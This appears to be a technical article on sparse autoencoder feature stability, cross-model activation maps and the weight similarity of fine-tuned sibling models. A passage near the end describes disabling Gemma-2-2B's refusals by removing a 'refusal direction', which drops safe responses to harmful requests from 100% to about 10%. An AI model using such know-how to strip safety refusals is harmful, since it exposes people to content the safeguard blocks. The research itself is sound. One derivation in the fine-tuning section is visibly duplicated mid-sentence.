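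Sparsity separates the signals. In the earlier example, the model's two neurons respond to the sum and the difference of a French signal and a computer-code signal. Few tokens are both French and code, so an autoencoder with one direction for each signal usually needs only one active feature, while an autoencoder whose directions matched the neurons would need two.

The usual measure of accuracy is explained variance:

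EV = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect autoencoder scores 1. One that always outputs the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative score.

An autoencoder's features come out in arbitrary order, so comparing two autoencoders requires pairing their features. One way is to pair features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity, which makes sense only if both autoencoders use the same coordinates. The other is to run the same text through both and pair features whose activations rise and fall together.

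### Two autoencoders for one model disagree

An autoencoder also starts from random weights, so its features depend on its own seed as well as on the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both paired it with the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features, and autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

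Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine autoencoders trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10.

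A low score between two models is weak evidence that they differ, because two autoencoders trained on the same model may score no higher.

The 2026 paper *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, examines the features that fail to recur. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, and compared decoder directions with the same 0.7 threshold. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an activity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

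Removing the unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing the stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features were also more often tied to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

However, the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space. For example, one autoencoder might have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets can express any vector in three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between directions from different sets is 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 they share no features.

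Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features nearly as well as its own. In artificial data where 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane, autoencoders recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but each of the 20 in only about a quarter of runs. A shared subspace can therefore produce unstable features, though the researchers acknowledge that some in real models may arise in other ways. The subspace spanned by unstable features in real models also has an effective dimension of around 60% of the stream's width, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance.

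They also trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2. The stable share of features fell sharply, so features recur in the trained model because of what it learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a sensible-sounding label doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

### What happens if the autoencoders share a seed?

Two autoencoders that start from the same initial weights can learn similar features for a reason unrelated to the models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. They warn that an earlier success in pairing features between layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this shared seed.

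*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) suggests that the features an autoencoder finds can depend heavily on its random seed. The study used three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. When two autoencoders were trained on the same model with different seeds, only 1 to 4% of features were each other's nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between an intact model and a lightly pruned copy, in which some weights were set to zero, the figure was often 50 to 80%.

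Borobia and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that their comparisons measure real effects of pruning, but a pruned model can't resemble the original more than the original resembles itself. They used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons across conditions, apparently for both autoencoders, and the most likely reason for the higher figure is that both started from the same initial weights. This would matter especially here because they trained on only 1.5 million tokens of text, which may have left many features close to their initial values.

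### Pairing features across language models

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to compare features across models. Decoder directions from Pythia-70M have 512 entries and those from Pythia-160M have 768, so cosines between them are undefined. Lan and colleagues instead paired features by how strongly their activity correlated across tokens, which required models with the same tokenizer.

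They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs whose top five tokens shared no keyword, and pairs in which one feature was the partner of several others. About 20% of the pairs typically remained.

Finally, they used two scores to test whether the paired features had similar relationships within each model. For example, if the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners should be close in the other. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main components and finds the linear combinations that correlate best across the sets. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between features in one model with the distances between their partners in the other.

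For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA similarity was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for the same features paired at random. RSA similarity was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Groups of features with related meanings also scored well. For 24 features about emotions in the two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features for countries scored lower in a comparison of two Gemma models, at 0.39 compared with 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance.

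The random pairings show that the similarity is real for the features that survived the filter. But the filter favours features that match across models, so the scores don't describe the roughly 80% it removed. SVCCA can give a high score even when one feature space is stretched considerably relative to the other, whereas RSA compares the distances themselves, and their correlation of 0.195 is low. Comparisons of activation geometry likewise found much less similarity between models in distances than in which inputs are related.

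### One rotation between two seeds

If two models have the same width, a more direct test is to train an autoencoder on one and apply it to the other. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, does this with nine seeds of Pythia-70M and with a toy transformer of about 104,000 weights that checks sequences of brackets.

Because the residual stream can be rotated without changing a model's outputs, there is no reason to expect an autoencoder for one seed to work on another as it stands. McCann therefore estimates the rotation from activations. Let A and B be the two models' centred activations on the same tokens, with a row for each token. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

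R = the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖BO − A‖².

If the singular value decomposition of BᵀA is UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. Multiplying B by R expresses the second model's activations in the first model's coordinates, so the first model's autoencoder can process them. The table gives the explained variance before and after this step.

| Models compared | Without rotation | After rotation |
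|---|---|---|
| Toy models with separate starts | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70M, separate seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| One Pythia-70M run, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 |

The ranges cover different points in the network, except in the last row, which is for one layer. In another group of toy models, which shared fixed input and output matrices, the rotation brought the autoencoder's score to within 0.025 of its score on the model it was trained on.

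These recoveries show that the seeds' activations correspond closely, but they don't establish that individual features do. In the shared-matrix toy group, McCann also fed the autoencoder random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations. The noise contained no features, yet the autoencoder reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder this permissive will do well on any input whose covariance matches that of the real activations.

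The activity of individual features is a better test. McCann applied an autoencoder trained on one seed to two Pythia models and correlated each feature's strength in one model with its strength in the other across tokens. The average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. With rotation, 15 to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the layer. So rotation accounts for a good part of the mismatch between seeds, but large differences remain in when particular features are active.

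### How random is the rotation?

McCann concludes that the rotation between two seeds is indistinguishable from one drawn uniformly at random. One piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix I, which would leave the coordinates unchanged. For a stream of width d,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries).

If the axes of one model don't tend to line up with the same axes of the other, the diagonal entries average about zero and the distance is √(2d), or 32 for Pythia-70M. The measured average was 31.99. The distance between the two checkpoints of a single run was 16.81, which corresponds to an average diagonal entry of about 0.72, so much of the orientation survived 140,000 steps of training.

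Reordering the axes alone could also give a distance of 32, but the nearest reordering was still 29.6 away from R. This agrees with the loss-barrier experiments, in which rotating coordinates worked better than reordering them. The eigenvalues of R were also spread around the unit circle, as they would be for a random rotation.

A random orientation is plausible because the software draws the initial weights from a distribution that is the same in every direction. But the tests can't show that every part of R is meaningful. Where activations barely vary, noise determines the best rotation, so that part of R would look random whatever the models had learned.

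### The puzzle of the matching decoders

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder for each Pythia seed and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann attributes this to the decoders agreeing while the encoders read from rotated coordinates.

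An autoencoder's decoder has to reproduce the stream its encoder reads. If two models' streams differ by a rotation, a feature's direction in one model should therefore be rotated in the other. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between the two directions is typically about 0.04. Even the closest of 16,384 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2 with the original.

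The autoencoders may simply have started from the same random weights and changed little during training. The paper doesn't report whether they shared an initialisation, but it describes a very small dataset of 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 tokens in total. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens, and even then two autoencoders for the same model shared only 42% of their features under a stricter criterion. If a common start explains why the decoders match, the match is not evidence about the Pythia models. Repeating the comparison with a different seed for each autoencoder would show whether it does.

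The results before and after rotation don't have this problem, because they come from applying one autoencoder to both models. But if that autoencoder had barely been trained, its features would be close to arbitrary directions, and the correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 would measure general agreement between the models' activations more than agreement on learned features.

### What does a successful map prove?

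Rotation is the strictest of several maps that researchers fit between models. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a fitted map, often an affine one, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. According to McCann, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, by Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), fits affine maps between the residual streams of language models of different sizes and uses them to transfer autoencoders. Training a large model's autoencoder can then start from a small model's, which saves substantial computation.

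An affine map from p numbers to q numbers has pq + q free parameters, or 262,656 for two models of width 512. If such a map is fitted to 500 tokens whose activations in the first model are linearly independent, it will reproduce the second model's activations exactly, even if they have been shuffled so that the pairs are meaningless. The map therefore has to be tested on new text, because it would fit those 500 tokens whether or not the models shared any structure.

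A rotation of the same width has 130,816 free parameters and can't stretch the activations. If two models' activations were unrelated and varied equally in all directions, the best rotation fitted to n tokens would give them an overall cosine of about 0.85√(d/n), where d is the width. With d = 512 and n = 65,536, that is about 0.08. McCann doesn't describe a separate batch for testing the rotation, but if the fit used all the Pythia tokens, overfitting is unlikely to explain the recovery.

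If a linear map fitted between two models also works on new text, then one model's activations are roughly a linear function of the other's. This may simply be because both models receive the same words. In the early layers, a map that only recognised the current token could already predict much of the target model's activations. Comparing the result with a map fitted between untrained models, or with predictions made from the tokens alone, would show how much of the similarity is not explained by the shared input.

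The paired examples help the map by specifying which vectors belong together. In 2025, Jha, Zhang and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) between models using two unpaired collections. Training requires translated vectors to look like genuine ones, to return to their starting points when translated back, and to keep their relationships to each other. The translations came close to the true embeddings even between different architectures. This can work only if the two collections have similar shapes, so vec2vec's success is good evidence of shared geometry. But vec2vec uses a nonlinear network and whole-text embeddings, so it doesn't show that individual features inside two language models correspond.

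### Does a transferred vector change behaviour?

A more demanding test is to insert a vector from one model into another and see whether it has the intended effect. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's output. To make one for sentiment, they can subtract the average activation on negative sentences from the average on positive ones.

McCann built three such vectors from one Pythia-70M seed, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to other seeds. They changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the original seed. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, is never negative, so it can show that a vector disrupts predictions but not that it pushes them the opposite way. In the toy models that shared an output matrix, a vector for bracket depth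 did work across seeds, because the shared matrix fixed its meaning.

The obvious remedy is to rotate the vector first. The paper recommends this but reports no results for it. In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists the improvement from rotation as a prediction.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tests inserting activations from one company's model into another's. A small nonlinear network learned to convert middle-layer activations between the models. In the retrieval test, a converted vector counted as correct if the nearest of 20 candidate vectors from the target model was for the same question. In the insertion test, the target model received the converted vector and generated up to 25 tokens. The output counted as correct if its representation was closest to that of the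 original question. As a control, the model received the vector for a different question.

| Source and target | Retrieval | Insertion | Insertion control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Random guessing would score 5%. Retrieval worked for the three pairs of models that predict text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, but failed for FLAN-T5, whose encoder also lets each token attend to later ones.

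The insertion result is fragile because it rests on seven successes in 30 trials. The trials used ten questions with three random seeds each, so as few as three questions could account for all seven successes. Even the successes conveyed the general subject more than the question itself. With the vector for "What is the square of 9?" inserted, Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture. The contrast with FLAN-T5 fits this conclusion, although it involves only one such model. The failures with Mistral-7B are harder to attribute to architecture, because Mistral-7B also differs from Phi-3-mini in size and instruction training. These failures still show that a map can recover the right activations far more often than chance without giving any control over what the target model writes.

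### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one autoencoder on several models at once instead of pairing features afterwards. *SharedSAE*, by Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), does this for four models with about a billion weights each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The models come from different developers and split text into tokens differently, so Ognev and colleagues aligned stretches of text that ended at the same point in all four.

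Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one numbered list of features. Training often selects the active features jointly across models, and it requires each model's feature strengths to help reconstruct the other models' activations. As a result, feature 812 can point in a different direction in each model, but it should be active on the same text in all of them.

Afterwards, each model could use the list on its own. Explained variance averaged 0.803, compared with 0.831 for autoencoders trained on one model each. For the same piece of text, the four models' sets of 128 features had an average of 59 in common. A typical feature's strengths in two models had a correlation of 0.785, which was 1.8 times the correlation for features paired after training separate autoencoders.

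Training directly encourages this agreement, so the 1.8 shows that separately trained autoencoders can miss correspondences, not that the models are more alike than earlier comparisons suggested. Ognev and colleagues also froze the list and attached models that hadn't been used to create it. A new encoder and decoder for Gemma-3 reached 98% of the explained variance of Gemma's own autoencoder, while a linear map from Gemma's activations into those of a model already covered reached only 69%. Models from different families therefore seem to share more information about when features are active than a single linear map between their streams can transfer.

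The features' effects on the output varied more between models than the inputs that triggered them. Steering with the same feature moved all four models towards the same concept, but features that detected single tokens had no steering effect. Scores for how well each feature reflected the input had an average correlation of only 0.52 between models, compared with 0.48 for scores of how well it influenced the output.

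## Why do models fine-tuned from one parent look so alike?

Researchers have to match up the parts of separately trained models in some way before comparing them, but they seldom need to do this for models fine-tuned from one parent. The raw weights of these models agree almost perfectly, entry by entry, and an autoencoder trained on one model often works on another. The weights agree mostly because fine-tuning changes them very little relative to their size, so they agree whatever the models have learned.

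### Adding a small change to a long vector

Write all the parent's weights as one long vector θ. Its two children have weights θ + u and θ + v, where u and v are their updates. Suppose that each update is r times as long as θ, and that u and v are perpendicular to θ and to each other. If θ has length 1, the dot product of the two children is

Models fine-tuned from one parent can look alike because they share the parent's weights, even when their fine-tuning updates are unrelated. Suppose θ is the parent's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and u and v are the updates from two fine-tuning runs. If all three vectors are orthogonal to each other, then (θ + u) · (θ + v) = θ·θ + θ·v + u·θ + u·v = 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1. The dot product comes entirely from the parent, and if the updates are small compared with θ, the cosine similarity between the two models is close to 1.

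By Pythagoras, each child has length √(1 + r²), so their cosine similarity is

1 / (1 + r²).

Models fine-tuned from one parent can look alike because each one's weights are the parent's weights plus a small update. Suppose two children have updates that are each r times as long as the parent's weight vector, and that these updates are orthogonal to the parent and to each other. The cosine between the two children's weights is then 1/(1 + r²), and the cosine between each child and the parent is 1/√(1 + r²). At r = 0.1, these are 0.990 and 0.995. The children's weights are nearly parallel even though their updates, which contain everything they learned after pretraining, have a cosine of 0.

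If the updates have a cosine of c with each other, the cosine between the children is (1 + cr²)/(1 + r²). At r = 0.1, this ranges only from 0.980, when one update is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when the updates are identical.

Separately trained models have no θ in common, so their expected cosine is close to zero. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) includes an example from OLMo 2. The main release of the 1B base model and the fine-tuned 1B model share a name, a developer and an architecture, but the cosine between their weights is 0.00. Altaf found the fine-tuned model's likely parent on a separate branch of the repository, and the cosine between those two models is 0.995. The update from that parent is 9.8% as long as the parent, so r = 0.098, for which the formula also gives 0.995.

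### How large are real updates?

Developers usually release a base model together with an "instruct" or "chat" version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Wang (2026) measured eight such pairs in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*. The table shows six of them, with the cosines the formulas give for each update size.

| Parent | Update size r | Parent–child cosine, formula | Parent–child cosine, measured | Two children with perpendicular updates, formula |
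|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | 1.000 | above 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 1.000 | above 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.999 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.994 | 0.991–0.995 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.988 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.976 |

The formula fits well except in the last row. Elsewhere, Wang gives r as 0.122 for Llama-3.2-1B, which would give a cosine of 0.993. Altaf's seven base–instruct pairs have updates of 1 to 13%, a similar range.

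Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight tensor (array of weights), but only slightly, so the cosine stays high. Of the 339 tensors in Qwen2.5-7B, only two small ones are identical in the base and instruct versions, and in Llama-3.1-8B none of the 291 are.

The size of an update depends on the kind of training. For OLMo 2 1B, the 9.8% comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Two further stages, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning, each changed the weights by less than 0.5%. LoRA adapters and similar methods produce much smaller updates than full fine-tuning, especially in the early layers, according to *NormTune* (2026). In three Llama models, *Weight Patching* (2026) found larger changes in the feed-forward weights than in the attention weights.

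Long enough training can greatly reduce the similarity. Alibaba made its Coder and Math models by continuing to pretrain Qwen2.5 base models on large amounts of code and mathematics. Wang found cosines of 0.53 to 0.75 between four of these models and their parents, and Altaf found 0.20 to 0.60 for three. Wang's averages may be higher because they include the normalisation weights. Altaf describes the updates as about as large as the weights themselves, which corresponds to r ≈ 1, where the formula gives a cosine of 0.71. These models resemble their parents much less than instruct models do, but still far more than a separately trained model would.

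### Neurons that stay where they are

A cosine of 0.999 also depends on the neurons being in the same order in both models. Wang randomly reordered the 8,960 feed-forward neurons in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, moving their weights with them so that the layer's output didn't change. The cosine between the parent's and child's feed-forward weights dropped from about 1.000 to 0.002. Reordering attention heads in three models lowered the cosine of the attention weights from at least 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15.

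Nothing in fine-tuning favors reordering neurons, and small updates can reorder only a few. To swap roles, two neurons would have to exchange weights. Their weight vectors are typically almost perpendicular, so each would change by about √2 times its length. If all neurons had weight vectors of equal length, an update r = 0.1 times as long as the full set of weights could swap only about r²/2 of the neurons, or 0.5%, even if it did nothing else.

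Models fine-tuned from one parent also inherit the coordinates of its residual stream. If the parent represents French text with a certain direction, a lightly fine-tuned copy will normally use almost the same direction, whereas a model trained from another seed is likely to use an unrelated one. Researchers can therefore compare the activations of models with the same parent coordinate by coordinate, without fitting a rotation first.

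*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared transformers that control robots in this way. It ran four siblings, each fine-tuned on a different group of tasks, on the same images. The cosines between their average activations were 0.998 to 0.999 in a middle layer and 0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer. These figures probably overstate how similarly the siblings respond to particular images, because averaging over images keeps what is constant in the activations and removes much of what varies between images.

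### Children of a pretrained model and models from scratch

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) is the classic comparison of the two kinds of model. It used copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. Some copies started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and others from random weights. Each then learned one of four tasks, such as diagnosing chest X-rays or recognising objects in quick drawings. The table gives CKA scores for the X-ray task at five depths.

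| Models compared | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two children | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Two models from scratch | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The scores for models trained from scratch are surprisingly low given that both models respond to the same pixels. The contrast between the rows is probably more reliable than the exact values. At every depth, the two children were more like each other than like their parent, so they had changed in similar ways as well as inheriting common features.

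The distances between the weights point the same way. For photographs of objects, two children were 193 apart and two models from scratch were 815 apart. The distance from child to parent was 165. If both children were that far from the parent, the distances also determine the cosine between their updates:

c = 1 − (distance between children)² / (2 × (distance to parent)²) = 1 − 193² / (2 × 165²) ≈ 0.3.

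The same calculation gives about 0.4 for clip art and for quick drawings, and 0.6 for X-rays. So the two updates had something in common, but it may be unrelated to the task. Weight decay, for example, would shrink the inherited weights of every child in the same way.

Neyshabur and colleagues also found that two children shared more mistakes with each other than with a model trained from scratch. They generally found no loss barrier between children, but clear barriers between models trained from scratch, even those that had started from the same random weights. Pretraining, unlike a shared random start, had brought the children into a low-loss region that they didn't leave.

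Most instruct models also seem to stay in their parent's region. For four parent–child pairs with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, Wang gradually replaced the child's layers with the parent's and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. The loss fell steadily. But it rose by about 2.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, which has the largest update in the table, and by 6.7 to 7.8 for Coder and Math models with 1.5 billion weights. Wang measured these rises from the child's own loss, so they aren't barriers in the strict sense, but they show that not every child can exchange parts with its parent.

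### Why siblings can be averaged

Averaging two children's weights gives θ + (u + v)/2. To see why the result often works, let f(x; θ) be one of the model's output scores for input x, and let g(x) be its gradient at the parent, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight. For a small enough update u,

f(x; θ + u) ≈ f(x; θ) + g(x)·u.

Applying the same approximation to the averaged model gives

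f(x; θ + (u + v)/2) ≈ ½ f(x; θ + u) + ½ f(x; θ + v).

The averaged model's outputs are therefore roughly the average of the two models' outputs. Both approximations use the same g(x) because both children are near the same parent, a common point that separately trained models don't have.

Researchers use this in "model soups", which average many fine-tuned copies of one model and often perform better than the individual copies. The Alignment Forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* points out that low barriers are probably necessary for a soup but not sufficient, because the average has to perform better than the copies, not just as well.

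Task vectors rely on the same approximation. A task vector is simply an update treated as something one can add, subtract or rescale. If u comes from fine-tuning on translation and v from fine-tuning on arithmetic, then

f(x; θ + u + v) ≈ f(x; θ) + g(x)·u + g(x)·v.

The combined model can do both tasks if g(x)·v is close to zero on translation inputs and g(x)·u is close to zero on arithmetic inputs. Subtracting u from the parent should make it worse at translation. But u can't be expected to have these effects on a model with a different parent, because each number in u was fitted to a particular neuron in a particular position in the original parent.

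The approximation gets worse as updates grow, so people often tune how much of an update to add. Altaf shrank the whole update that turns the base Qwen3-0.6B into its instruct version to an average of 75% of its original size. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 62.3% to 65.8%, but a similar reduction appeared to lower accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

Even a small update can ruin a model. Altaf added random numbers to the base model's weights, scaled so that each matrix changed by as much as in the real update. GSM8K accuracy fell from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%. The real update produced an instruct model that scores 64.5% with its own prompt format. The ruined model's weights are about as close to the parent's as the instruct model's are, so two models can have a cosine near 1 and still differ greatly in what they can do.

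Training evidently moves the weights in directions that do little damage. *Revisiting the Role of Pretrained Weights in Model Merging*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a partial explanation for vision and vision-language models. It reports that along the strongest directions of the pretrained weight matrices, the loss over many tasks has almost no slope and mostly curves upwards. The parent is already close to the best position along those directions, so any child gains little by moving along them. Merging worked better when the researchers put the children's updates mainly into the remaining directions.

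### How far do the activations move?

Small changes to weights can add up over many layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. For OLMo 2 32B, CKA between the two stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The comparison used up to 1,000 inputs. With so few, CKA can be high even for unrelated models of this width, so the drop is more informative than the high scores before it.

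*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers, in four models and on every task. This may be partly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers receive the accumulated changes of all the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues also found larger weight changes in the later layers, but in Gemma-2-2B, Wang found the largest changes in the middle layers and the smallest in the late ones.

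How alike a parent and its fine-tuned child look also depends on the text used to compare them. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma-2-9B. Layers at the same depth had similar activations throughout on web text, but the later layers were much less alike on prompts that test instruction following, so a comparison on web text alone would have missed most of what the instruct version had learned.

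*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured how much pairs of models differ in the probabilities they assign to text. The median difference was 0.40 bits per byte for 66 parent–child pairs, 0.95 for random pairs of the same model type, such as two Llama models, and 2.2 for pairs of different types. The children's predictions were clearly closer to their parents' than to other models', but fine-tuning had changed them by far more than a weight cosine of 0.99 might suggest.

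### Do a parent's features still work in its child?

An autoencoder trained on a parent model's activations can usually reconstruct its child's activations without any conversion. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths each, and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Switching from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3%.

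By contrast, researchers had to fit a map before they could transfer between separately trained models, such as McCann's rotation or the affine map in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. A large fine-tuning update can prevent transfer even between related models. Autoencoders for the first Gemma 2B model fail on its chat version, and Wang measured an unusually large update for that pair, 61% of the parent's length.

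Galichin and colleagues checked whether the transfer worked only because the activations had hardly changed. For 13 to 17% of tokens, the cosine between the base and chat activations was below 0.9. Even on these tokens, the autoencoder's squared error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so it was reconstructing what was specific to the chat model as well as what the two models shared. The active features often differed between the two models, with an overlap of 0.1 to 0.5. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly uses existing features in new contexts, which they call feature drift.

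Good reconstruction is limited evidence for this, since some autoencoders reconstruct even random noise well if its covariance is right. A test on refusals in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B is more convincing. It approximated the known "refusal direction" by combining the directions of the 64 base-model features that became most active in the chat model on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Removing this combined direction from the activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. A combination of features chosen from the base model's activations reduced it only to about 70%, and the two sets had just five features in common. But the first combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the known refusal direction, so the chat model may also have learned something that the base autoencoder doesn't capture.

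Two other studies are consistent with this. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It found that autoencoders trained on the base model also worked on the instruct version at every depth tested except the deepest. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and found that the changes were concentrated in a small subset of features. Switching those features off made the model much worse at mathematics than switching off random ones did.

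A base autoencoder can't represent something entirely new well, so researchers also use crosscoders, which learn one list of features from both models at once. A crosscoder reads the parent's activation h_p and the child's activation h_c for the same token and computes one strength zᵢ for each feature i. Each feature has a direction in the parent, pᵢ, and another in the child, cᵢ. Training minimises

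‖h_p − Σ zᵢpᵢ‖² + ‖h_c − Σ zᵢcᵢ‖² + α Σ zᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖).

If pᵢ shrinks to nearly zero while cᵢ stays long, the feature appears to be specific to the child. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work that found such features for using tools and for apologising.

However, the last term can also make a feature that both models share look new in the child. If the feature contributes only a little to the parent's activations, the penalty for keeping pᵢ can exceed the gain in accuracy, and training then removes pᵢ. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) addresses artefacts caused by this sparsity pressure. The reliability of a count of child-specific features therefore depends on how well the method prevents these artefacts.

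### When siblings go separate ways

Models fine-tuned from one parent don't always end up in the same low-loss region. Juneja and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of BERT on the same task. According to *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, pairs of these copies often had a barrier of higher loss between them, and copies without a barrier between them generalised to unfamiliar data in similar ways. Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data, had no barriers between them.

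The post suggests that longer pretraining leaves the parent deeper in one region, so all the models fine-tuned from it stay there. It also speculates that large language models, which typically see their data only once, would be more like BERT, but it does not test this. The pairs Wang examined mostly suggest the opposite, though each pair compares a parent with a model fine-tuned from it, not two models fine-tuned from the same parent.

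More recently, *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compared six siblings fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each was trained with a different objective on a stronger model's solutions to maths problems. All six runs used LoRA adapters with the same initial weights. The table compares five of the weight updates with the sixth, from SFT, which trains the model to imitate every solution, right or wrong.

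| Objective | Cosine with the SFT update |
|---|---|
| RFT: imitate only correct solutions | 0.977 |
| RIFT: weight solutions by whether they are correct | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO: compare solutions to the same problem | about 0.74 |
| DFT: give less weight to tokens the model finds unlikely | 0.572 |
| DPO: prefer a correct solution to a wrong one | about 0.06 |

SFT, RFT and RIFT thus changed the weights in almost the same way, while offline GRPO and DFT changed them in partly different directions. All five reached 87 to 88% accuracy on GSM8K. DPO reached 93.5% with an update 13 times shorter, and the late-layer CKA between the DPO model and some of the others was only about 0.45.

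In Nikolich and colleagues' experiments, the DPO model may have stayed near its parent while the others moved away and got worse. It was trained with a tenth of the others' learning rate and about a fortieth of their data, and the original model already scored 94.0%. This explanation seems more likely than theirs, which is that DPO is a separate solution behind a loss barrier.

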